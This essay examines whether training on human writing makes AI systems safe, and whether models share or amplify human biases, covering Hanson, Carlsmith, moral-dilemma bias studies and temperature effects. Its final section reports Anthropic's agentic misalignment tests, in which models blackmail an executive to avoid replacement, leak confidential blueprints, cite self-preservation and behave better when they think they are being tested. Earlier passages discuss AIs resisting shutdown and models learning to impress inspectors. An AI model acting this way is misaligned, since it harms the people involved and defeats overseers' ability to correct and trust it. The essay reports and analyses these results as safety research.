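Cosmos Institute also cites an experiment that tested models against thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where players can return favours and insults, base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. In single-round games, the post-trained models did better. This is good evidence that base models have learned how people cooperate and retaliate. It doesn't show that the models themselves tend to cooperate, because predicting spite requires learning the same things.

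### AI as humanity's descendants

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, says that AI systems will not only resemble people but are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and their descendants, which he thinks has been mostly culture rather than DNA for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers now give AI systems human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, which those systems will pass on to the systems they build.

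Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth because people in space might eventually outnumber those who stayed behind and kill them. The settlers would be descendants of people on Earth, so he thinks it makes no sense to treat them as an enemy before they exist. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson argues that we should worry about descendants with greater abilities and different values, and that it doesn't matter much whether they are machines or flesh and blood. He says parents have always faced this problem, which is why they try to pass on their values.

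One reader of Hanson's comment replied that human generations rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate the people who came before them. If Hanson thinks AI values will differ from ours no more than our grandchildren's will, that is a factual claim that needs evidence.

Hanson also calls it an evolutionary mistake to fight one's descendants. But people don't have to want what natural selection favours. Many use contraception, for example. If AI systems killed everyone and then kept up human music and markets for a million years, human "genes" in his sense would have survived, but few people would find that reassuring. Being descended from us would make AI safer only if it also inherited our tendency not to kill the people we descend from.

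### Knowing what kindness means

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data makes AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they think this "doesn't help much." The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the analogy of a million monkeys at typewriters. They are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare, especially if someone corrects their typing errors, but they will almost certainly produce neither. A model that has read so much about kindness may likewise have aims with some connection to it, but it would have to care about kindness in exactly the right way. Chatbots already know a great deal about friendship, yet some seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic.

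Someone can understand people without caring about them. A con artist may understand trust better than his victims do, and he uses that understanding to rob them.

Cosmos Institute replies that a language model's skill lies in using human norms, so the model may not be able to be indifferent to them. This is doubtful, because con artists use norms fluently without caring about them. Cosmos Institute also concedes that being able to play a saint and a villain equally well doesn't make an actor a saint. Post-training can build on the model's knowledge of norms, but it still has to select the good character.

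Carlsmith answers that a concept can be useful without being exactly right. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour throughout training. The two AIs may disagree about strange cases but still agree about the dangerous ones. Two honest people might similarly disagree about whether planning a surprise party involves lying, though neither would falsify a company's accounts. Image classifiers can usually recognise cats in new photographs, even though researchers can fool them with altered pictures that would not fool a person.

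How closely an AI's concept must match the human one depends on what the AI does with it. An AI that only has to notice and reject dishonest plans can tolerate some error. The risk is greater for an AI that searches for the best possible world, because the option it scores highest may score so well only because of a mistake in its values. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to build AI that follows instructions safely, rather than AI that people would trust to run the universe. He admits that this is hard too, since a system determined to reach a long-term goal and never to lie might find a way to take over without lying.

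### An ordinary person with unlimited power

Suppose developers perfectly copied the values of an ordinary, decent person into an AI. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether anyone could trust even a human being with total control of the future.

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are fragile. An all-powerful AI that shared every human value except avoiding boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. His general idea is that two sets of values can agree about familiar choices but disagree completely about the best possible outcome. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning applies to humans as well as machines.

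If Ann wants people to feel happy, and Ben wants this only when what makes them happy is real, they could serve on a town council for 20 years and agree about every park and school. But if they had the power to rebuild the world, Ann might connect everyone to machines that simulate a perfect life, and Ben might consider that future almost worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends hold views like Ann's. He quotes Scott Alexander, who compares such views to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland before separating towards distant cities, so people who travel only on the shared stretch don't need to know which line they are on.

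A faithful copy of an ordinary person might be a good neighbour but a disastrous ruler of the universe. Most people care more about themselves and their families than about strangers. That preference does little harm in a shopkeeper who has competitors and obeys the law, but it could do enormous harm in a ruler whom nobody could remove. The copy's values might also change. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to end up with strange values when it thinks through the conflicts among its messy motives, and Carlsmith notes that human motives are messy too.

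Human likeness could make an AI harder to correct. Carlsmith observed in a December 2025 talk that people don't let others shut them down and don't like being brainwashed. A faithful copy of a person would presumably feel the same about being switched off or retrained. Carlsmith suggests the conscientious objector as a possible model for a correctable AI. Such an AI would refuse to take part in something abhorrent but would not try to stop its developers from retraining it or shutting it down. Some people behave like this, such as soldiers who refuse an order and then accept arrest, but they are unusual.

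Carlsmith still thinks many people, if given total power, would produce a much better future than a paperclip maximiser would. But he takes the argument as a reason to worry about the balance of power as well as about values. People have never all wanted the same things, and they live together partly because nobody is strong enough to impose their wishes on everyone else. Replacing one all-powerful AI with many rival ones would not solve the problem by itself, though, because the rivals might keep each other in check and still have no reason to look after people.

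### Values that include leaving others alone

In the argument about Ann and Ben, values are opinions about what the world should contain. But many people also have values about how to treat people who disagree with them. Ann might believe that everyone would be happier in a machine and still refuse to force Ben into one.

Carlsmith develops this answer in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), where Clippy is the paperclip maximiser. He imagines a community of people who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their money on filling garages and warehouses with paperclips. Their neighbours may find this odd, but a tolerant society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors. AI systems could likewise have peculiar tastes without threatening anyone if they learned from human ethics to respect other people's lives, property and freedom. They would not need to share all our values.

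Tolerance does not address every fear about AI, however. Suppose the paperclip lovers were cleverer and harder-working than everyone else, and gradually came to control most of the universe's resources by honest means. They would never hurt anyone, and other people would have plenty of room to live as they liked. Carlsmith would still consider it a catastrophic waste if nearly everything became paperclips, and on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition this could be an existential catastrophe.

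People's tolerance is also questionable. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* kind notes that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that millions of ordinary people went along with each. People's kindness depends heavily on whom they count as part of their group, and they often show none to animals. An AI that copied this pattern could be devoted to other AI systems and treat humans the way humans treat chickens.

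Another commenter, on *The technology of liberalism*, argues that how decently people treat each other depends on how widely the power to attack is spread among them. On this account, democracy became possible once it was easy to teach a peasant to shoot a knight. If so, tolerance is another restraint that comes from outside the person, and an AI that nobody could threaten might not keep it. This can't be the whole explanation, since most parents are gentle with newborns, who can't retaliate. But parents have strong feelings for their babies, and an AI might not have such feelings for us.

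Yudkowsky agrees that people can be nice in this sense, but he expects their niceness to depend on something very specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, that AI will not acquire by default. Alignment by default says that AI can acquire niceness from the writing of nice people.

### The proposal to keep AI ignorant of people

If knowledge of people can be dangerous, one option is to build AI with as little of it as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI asked safety researchers to put more work into this approach. They used "human models" to mean anything a system learns about what people approve of or how they think and behave.

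Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern about giving an AI knowledge of humans is that it makes the system harder to check. As an invented example, suppose an AI produces 100 designs for a city's transport network, half of them good, and human inspectors approve 45 of the 50 good ones. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about the inspectors, perhaps only 5 of the bad designs also look good to them, so 90% of the approved designs are good. If it has learned what impresses inspectors, perhaps 40 of the bad designs get through, and only about 53% of the approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to students who study past exams instead of the subject.

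They also worry that a programming mistake, such as a sign error, could make a system pursue the opposite of its goal. This would be worse if the goal were satisfying human preferences than if it were solving puzzles. A system that understands people would also be better at manipulating them and hiding what it was doing. And a very detailed model of a person might be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these reasons decisive, because an AI that knows nothing about people is hard to use. Even if it proved theorems brilliantly, someone would have to turn "make this city easier to get around" into a precise problem without leaving out anything that matters. An AI could also learn something about people even from the puzzles they write. And systems that learn from people might perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at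 all, and should decide which at the start. They suggest that AI trained in virtual worlds would be less likely to learn about people than AI trained on human text and video.

Developers of general-purpose AI mostly trained their systems on human text, which was plentiful and already contained examples of reasoning about almost everything. A system that started from nothing might have needed something like evolution to learn to reason in general. Training on text also made the systems easy to instruct. A user can type "plan a bus network" without explaining that the buses should stop where people live. Narrow systems can still do without such knowledge of people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, doesn't need information about human preferences to predict the shapes of proteins.

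The knowledge that lets a model understand a vague request also helps it tell people what they want to hear. A human-like model may therefore be easier to understand, while its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe.

### Selecting the better traits and keeping them

Cosmos Institute accepts that models "inherit all of us", including the worst of us. Human likeness would make AI safe only if developers could reliably select the better traits and those traits lasted.

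Selection is difficult even for someone optimistic about human nature. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers a hypothetical AI that works much more like a brain than today's models do. If people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI with good social motives probably can too. But according to the essay, how to write code that would produce those motives is an unsolved problem. Developers don't have to code a language model's motives, but they still have to reward the right behaviour, and they can't always tell honest work from work that only looks honest.

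Making good traits last may be harder still. *Making alignment a law of the universe* compares them with knowledge of gravity. A model with a false belief about gravity will make mistakes in many tasks, so further training tends to correct the belief. But if a model becomes slightly less kind, its code may run just as well, and nothing corrects the change. The essay proposes changing the training data so that unkind behaviour makes a model fail at its tasks, which would make kindness more durable.

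The evidence on how long the effects of training last is mixed. Cosmos Institute describes a 2024 study in which models tended to return to their pre-training behaviour when later training removed or contradicted what they had learned in post-training. It finds this somewhat reassuring because the underlying model still understands human norms. But that model can also produce the full range of human behaviour, so returning to it does not guarantee good behaviour. The effects of pre-training itself may last longer. Tice and colleagues report in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that the benefit of adding examples of well-behaved AI persisted through more than four million examples of assistant training. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay points out that this benefit could still fade if future systems keep learning while people use them.

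Good traits would also have to carry over to situations that no human writer has described. A model may have learned what consent means for a hospital patient, but it might one day have to apply the concept to a digital mind that can be copied. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that AI systems will often have to extend human concepts in this way, and that they need to do so in ways people would accept.

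Cosmos Institute names two findings that would count against its view. One is that base models are equally human-like whatever the prompt. The other is that developers can align an agent just as easily when its training includes nothing from humans. These are fair tests of whether human writing contributes to alignment, but not of whether it contributes enough to make a model safe. A better test of safety would be to train a well-behaved model much further on long tasks where it could secretly cheat, and measure whether it stayed honest.

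## Do models share human errors of judgment, and are theirs larger?

Language models share some human errors of judgment, and on a few tests their errors are larger than people's. On other tests, recent models avoid the human error or make the opposite one. They also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as giving different moral advice because a question was reworded to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". The results depend heavily on which bias researchers test and how they ask about it.

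### How researchers measure a bias

Most bias tests work like the anchoring test with the 74% figure. Researchers ask a question with and without an irrelevant element, repeat each version several times and compare the average answers. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* gives the formula:

s = k × (average with the irrelevant element − average without it) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options on the answer scale, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually show. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between −1 and 1. If a model choosing among 11 options averages 5.0 without the anchor and 6.6 with it, its score is 1.6 ÷ 10, or 0.16. A score of −0.16 would mean that the anchor, an irrelevant number, had shifted the model's answers equally far the other way, which is no more rational but is not the bias people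 usually show.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) provides 30,000 tests for detecting 30 cognitive biases in language models. Several teams use these tests.

A positive score shows that a model shares a bias, but not that the model amplifies it. To show amplification, researchers also have to ask people the same questions in the same format and find a smaller shift in their answers. Showing that a model exaggerates the errors in its training text is harder still, because someone would have to measure how often the text contains them.

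Comparisons with people can also mislead when researchers report Cohen's d, which divides the change in the average answer by the standard deviation of the answers. A model's answers usually vary much less across repeated runs than answers vary across people. Suppose a flattering article raises a politician's average rating by one point, both among people and across a model's runs. If the standard deviation is 2 points for the people and 0.5 for the model, d is 0.5 for the people and 2 for the model. The model looks four times as biased, although the article changed both averages by the same amount.

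Some of the broadest evidence for amplification comes from work by Cui and colleagues, reviewed in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026). GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments. The effects were often larger than in people, and some appeared where the original researchers had found none. Some of the exaggeration may be real, but a narrow spread of answers makes any shift look larger when measured in standard deviations, and makes even a tiny one statistically significant.

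### Inaction and the word "no"

The best evidence for amplification comes from moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Thirteen of the dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, set the greater good against a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set it against self-interest.

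People often prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting, a tendency known as omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than the participants, and usually endorsed inaction whether or not acting would have broken a rule. In the dilemmas about self-interest, the models were more altruistic than the participants.

Figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that these two results overlap. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action. But when altruism meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average. Their extra altruism therefore came from cases where altruism meant doing nothing.

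In a second study, with 474 people (490 in an earlier draft, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*), Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" meant acting in some versions and not acting in others. They preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models also tended to answer "no", whether that meant acting or not acting.

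A third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. For example, someone might be on an important call when a roommate needs help. One version asks whether to leave the call, and the other whether to stay on it. Answering "no" to both is contradictory. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

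The models amplified a human bias towards inaction. They also had a bias towards answering "no", which people barely showed. The paper's title describes both biases as amplified, but the second is closer to a new flaw.

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards "no", even when "no" meant agreement. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that merely changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgments. They concluded that some earlier claims about those judgments "cannot be upheld".

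Because labels had haphazard effects, Huang (2026) tested why models favour "no" in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. A model may favour the verdict, the word itself or its position, since "no" is often the last option. Huang varied the three separately in 1.35 million trials with ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models. With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 towards "no", where −1 is the maximum. The word accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for rejection.

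GPT-5.6-Luna had nearly the opposite problem. It looked consistent on the ordinary test, where its pull was only −0.08. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing.

Huang also found that wording matters most when a model is undecided, and describes the pattern with this equation:

P(endorse the action) = σ((θ ± m) ÷ s), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

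The model's own view of the action is θ, which runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favor). The strength of the wording's pull is m, which is added to θ for one wording and subtracted for the other, and s measures how gradually the model moves from "no" to "yes" as its view changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.1. If the model is undecided, with θ at 0, it endorses the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If θ is 0.6, the figures are 99.9% and 99.3%. The same weakness would therefore look large in a test of close dilemmas and could be missed in a test of easy ones. This also complicates comparisons with people, since a dilemma that is close for a model may be easy for them.

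Most of the problem disappeared when the models could answer in their own words. About 97.5% of 23,035 replies contained a clear decision, and these decisions agreed well with the same models' ratings on a scale. This suggests that the models had fairly stable moral views, which the yes/no format distorted. It does not explain the omission bias, which is a preference for one kind of action over another rather than for a particular word.

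### Essays about Putin

People sometimes change their opinions to fit what they have done. Harvard University's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) gives the example of smokers who learn that smoking is deadly but, instead of quitting, may question the evidence or remember a grandmother who smoked heavily and lived to 90. The psychologist Leon Festinger called the discomfort behind such changes cognitive dissonance. In a standard test, experimenters gently persuade people to argue for something they don't believe. People who feel they chose to make the argument tend to change their opinions more.

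In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its opinion of him. In some runs they told it which essay to write, and in others they let it choose. On one rating, the gap between runs with positive and negative essays was 2.6 standard deviations when the researchers assigned the essay and 3.3 when the model had a choice. Having a choice raised the ratings after a positive essay by about 0.8 standard deviations but made no difference after a negative one.

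These effects look very large by the standards of psychology, but the statistics come from 150 runs of the same model in each group, not 150 different people. The effect of the essay alone is unsurprising, because a model that has just written a page of praise is likely to keep praising. The effect of choice is more interesting because choosing the topic gives the model no new information about Putin.

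In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argue that the result can be explained without anything like a self, because everything in a conversation, including words about choice, can affect what a model writes next. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they offer further data. Mimicry is enough to cause a problem for users, because a model that has argued for a bad investment may become a worse judge of it. But the experiment is weak evidence that a model is motivated to protect a self-image, rather than just making an error.

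### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Researchers study a model's decisions to find prejudice that it does not state openly. In a 2024 experiment described by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. Several widely used models were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. The same models described African Americans in positive terms when asked about them directly.

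Marin-Llobet and colleagues treat this as amplification because the stereotypes were more negative than anything people now willingly say. But this compares models' answers on an indirect test with what people openly admit, and people conceal prejudice too. To show that the models were worse, researchers would have to give people today the same indirect test. The result is serious either way, because a model that sentences people according to their dialect is dangerous even if some judges do the same.

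Like people, models also judge competence and trustworthiness from the shape of a face. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models selecting candidates came to prefer some invented social groups over others, although the candidates were equally good. The training text can't have contained prejudices about these groups, but the models might have learned a more general human habit from it, like that of a manager who hires one excellent worker from a small town and then favours everyone from there.

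### Human errors that models lack

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. In one example, a patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate, who sounds better but loses more patients. Models resisted confirmation bias fairly well and did worst on questions that invited stereotypes, such as guessing a person's job from their clothes.

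The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether models are more biased than people. The percentages also include guesses, and a model that picked at random among three answers would choose the biased one a third of the time. Some of the "errors" are debatable. One question offers a certain 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues count choosing the certain 100 as biased, but someone who needed 100 coins for the rent would be sensible to take them. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many human shortcuts work well in most situations, so removing them all might make a model's decisions worse.

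When researchers compare models with people, the models often lack the human bias. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports on 16 bias effects from a large human sample. Google's Gemma-4-31B reproduced only five of them, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most, with 11. One of the effects was probability matching. If a wheel lands on red 70% of the time, the best strategy is to bet on red every time, but many people bet on it only about 70% of the time. In this test, only 30% of people chose the best strategy, whereas every model chose it.

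Omission bias, the human error that Cheung and colleagues found exaggerated, was much weaker in the same study. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in a vaccination scenario, while the reported refusal rates for five models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Perhaps the models had learned so much about the benefits of vaccines that they were repeating a familiar conclusion. Still, a strong bias towards inaction in one set of dilemmas does not show that models have a general one.

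Models sometimes show the reverse of a human bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen on six biases. Only anchoring went in the usual human direction, with an average score of 0.16. Framing averaged −0.34, meaning that wording affected the models in the opposite direction from people. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, averaged −0.59. The author suggests that training models to sound rational may have overcorrected them. With only five scenarios for each bias, the statistical evidence for a reversal is strong for framing but not for loss aversion.

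A hospital that used one of these models to compare treatments could get different recommendations from equivalent descriptions of the same treatments. An auditor who checked the model only for the human framing effect would miss this problem.

### Too agreeable and too alike

Models asked to simulate groups of people tend to produce a more pleasant world than the real one. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models simulate group chats between characters with different jobs. The characters were more positive than people in real chats, repeated each other more, and stuck to the first topic longer. The models also invented far too many characters with prestigious jobs.

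For jobs, the researchers could compare the models with both the real world and a large collection of books.

| Type of work | Share of the world's workers | Share of job mentions in books | Share of characters the models invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6% to 62.2% |
| Managerial | 3.5% | 13.6% | Up to 13.5% |
| Farm or elementary work | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% to 6.4% |

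The models greatly exaggerated the number of professionals compared with the world's workforce, but most of the exaggeration disappears when they are compared with the books. They seem to have reproduced a distortion that writers had already introduced, and to have amplified it only a little. Politeness may have a different source, because Bian and colleagues found that the human ratings used in post-training favoured cheerful, repetitive answers.

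Models' estimates of the risk from AI itself also vary much less than those of AI researchers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from zero to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including surveys of experts, so their agreement is poor evidence about the actual risk. Someone who consulted several models might mistake that agreement for a consensus.

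### Pre-training or post-training?

Itzhak and colleagues appear to disagree with Cheung and colleagues about where biases come from. In the swapping experiment, the models' biases depended more on the base model than on the example answers used for later training. Cheung and colleagues blame the later training. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases.

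A base model may look unbiased only because it answers questions almost at random. Centaur had learned to answer such questions, so its lack of bias is better evidence that the chatbots' bias comes from their training.

The swapping experiment supports its conclusion less strongly than the phrase "planted in pretraining" suggests. Itzhak and colleagues gave each finished model 32 bias scores and measured how neatly the models fell into groups based on those scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by example answers scored 0.03, and random grouping scored 0.01. Base models clearly mattered more than example answers, but the groups overlapped a lot. When the team compared individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, both the base model and the examples had a statistically significant effect. Some biases also varied by chance, from near zero after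 one round of training to much larger after an identical round with a different random starting point.

Itzhak and colleagues found their main result again, that biases follow the base model, in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on the same two collections of conversations.

The two teams also asked different questions. Itzhak and colleagues wanted to know why finished models differ from each other, while Cheung and colleagues wanted to know what changes when a base model becomes a chatbot. A base model could influence how later training affects it, even if it shows no bias before that training. Similarly, two people might react differently to the same drug because of their genes, although neither would have reacted without it.

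The two teams also studied different kinds of later training. Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, told Dolan that developers cannot rely on people's ratings of a chatbot's replies to detect such biases. Raters who see one reply at a time might, for example, reward cautious advice without seeing that the model gives the opposite advice when the question changes. The swapping experiment did not test that explanation because it used only example answers. The evidence so far suggests that both stages of training matter, and that how much each contributes varies by bias.

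### How a small preference can become a large one

A model can exaggerate a tendency simply through the way it chooses its words. Developers and users can adjust a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each continuation as often as its learned probability suggests. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options. For two possible answers, with a learned probability p for the first, the chance of getting that answer at temperature T is:

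p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose that 60% of the relevant text favours one answer and the model has learned exactly that proportion. At temperature 0.5, it gives that answer 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) of the time, or about 69%, and at 0.2, about 88%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the majority answer every time.

Sampling at a low temperature can enlarge or shrink a measured bias. Suppose an irrelevant detail moves a model's learned probability of giving an answer from 50% to 60%. At temperature 1, the shift is 10 percentage points. At 0.2, it is 38 points, because the 60% becomes 88% while the 50% stays the same. A shift from 90% to 95% almost vanishes at 0.2, since the model gives the likelier answer nearly every time in both cases.

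Low temperature might explain some of the exaggeration in studies that used it, but it does not explain every result. Huang and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* both used a temperature of 1 and still found large biases. Lowering the temperature also cannot reverse a preference, so it does not explain why models lean the opposite way from people on framing.

Writing about bias could be another source of these errors. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits, because 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas, but the models still favoured Tenits in later choices.

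Yechiam and Tarabeih then showed the models summaries of three scientific reviews of loss aversion, which estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as an equal gain. Models that had seen a higher estimate became more averse to losses, although the reviews described loss aversion as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on human errors could become self-fulfilling. But they had told the models to answer using only the information in the summary, which a model could reasonably have taken as a request to imitate the people described. The experiment also tested only the effect of text in the prompt, not what a model learns from such papers in training.

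### Longer reasoning and newer models

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* found no sign that reasoning at length before answering makes models less biased, though one would expect it to if human biases come from hasty judgment. Reasoning models scored an average of 0.03 higher on bias size than similar models without reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance. Longer reasoning didn't reliably shrink biases either. Asking the models to repeat every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which could also be chance.

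However, the models reasoned only briefly in this experiment. The researcher allowed up to 8,192 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, but GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 on average, whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 at most. The results are therefore little evidence of how a model would do if it worked on a decision for an hour.

Other experiments found partial improvements. Huang reports that reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning nearly removed the effect of an option's position, but the bias towards the word itself remained. Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models of similar size, but did not improve comparably on other biases.

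Reasoning can also replace a human-like error with a different one. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) examined cases where strict logic and ordinary understanding differ. If a father says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten dollars", most people take him to mean that he won't pay unless the lawn is mowed, although his sentence doesn't logically imply that. Models without reasoning tended to favour the everyday interpretation, while reasoning models favoured the formal one. An assistant that interpreted people this literally would misunderstand many ordinary requests.

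Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim that bias in AI "intensifies across model generations". The best support they cite is research in which covert prejudice in models' decisions survived alignment training and grew as models became larger. The study of 16 human effects also offers some support, since DeepSeek V3 reproduced seven of them and the later V4-Flash reproduced 11.

Newer and larger models are not generally more biased than older and smaller ones. In tests by Knipper and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash avoided the biased answer 60% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 73%. Larger models were also generally less biased, though the improvement levelled off. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had found on classic psychology tests. This is weaker evidence than it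 seems, because the tests and their answers are widely available online and the models could have memorised them. Huang used a more elaborate test and found that neither release date nor size predicted how biased a model was. Some of the newest models had large biases and others had small ones.

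## Do harmful motives come from human writing or from training for reward?

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic ran 16 leading models through the email test that Boudry calls ham-fisted, in which an AI agent can blackmail an executive over an affair to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, though nobody had told the models to threaten anyone. Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then chose it anyway, so this was not an error of judgment like anchoring.

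One explanation is imitation, meaning that the models learned from human writing what a cornered agent does. Novels and news reports contain plenty of blackmail, and many science fiction stories are about machines that resist shutdown. Another explanation is reward, meaning that developers trained the models to get high scores and the scoring favoured ruthlessness, perhaps in tasks that had nothing to do with blackmail.

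The goal explanation doesn't require a fault in the training. In the main version of the test, Anthropic told the model that its primary goal was to serve American interests, and the company in the scenario planned to replace it with a system that had other priorities. On this explanation, blackmail was a means to the assigned goal, as instrumental convergence predicts.

Anthropic varied the scenario in ways that help separate these explanations. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and read in emails that its replacement would have exactly the same priorities. In another, the company was moving away from the model's assigned goal but had no plan to replace it, and a supposed rival firm asked it for confidential blueprints.

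| Model | Blackmail, with an assigned goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with the threat alone | Leaking blueprints, with the goal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 behaved much as the goal explanation predicts. It blackmailed and leaked when it had a goal to protect, and hardly ever blackmailed when it had none. Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it blackmailed in 86% of runs even when it had no assigned goal and its replacement would carry on the same work. In this version, some models' written reasoning expressed distrust of the company's description of the replacement, and some simply stated that self-preservation was critical.

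When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The content of the goal also mattered. Anthropic gave Opus 4 eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and all of them led to some leaks. The leak rate ranged from 2% for a goal of putting ethical principles first to 84% for a goal about individual autonomy.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic adjusted the scenario until its own models misbehaved, and it closed off honest alternatives, for example by making the chief executive unreachable. It also put the affair next to the replacement plan. Anthropic compares this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown in the first act of a play should go off later. Boudry's objection is similar.

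But one result doesn't fit the idea that the model is just finishing a story. Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. A model could learn from training with graders to behave well when it thinks it is being tested.

### Why Anthropic blames the training text

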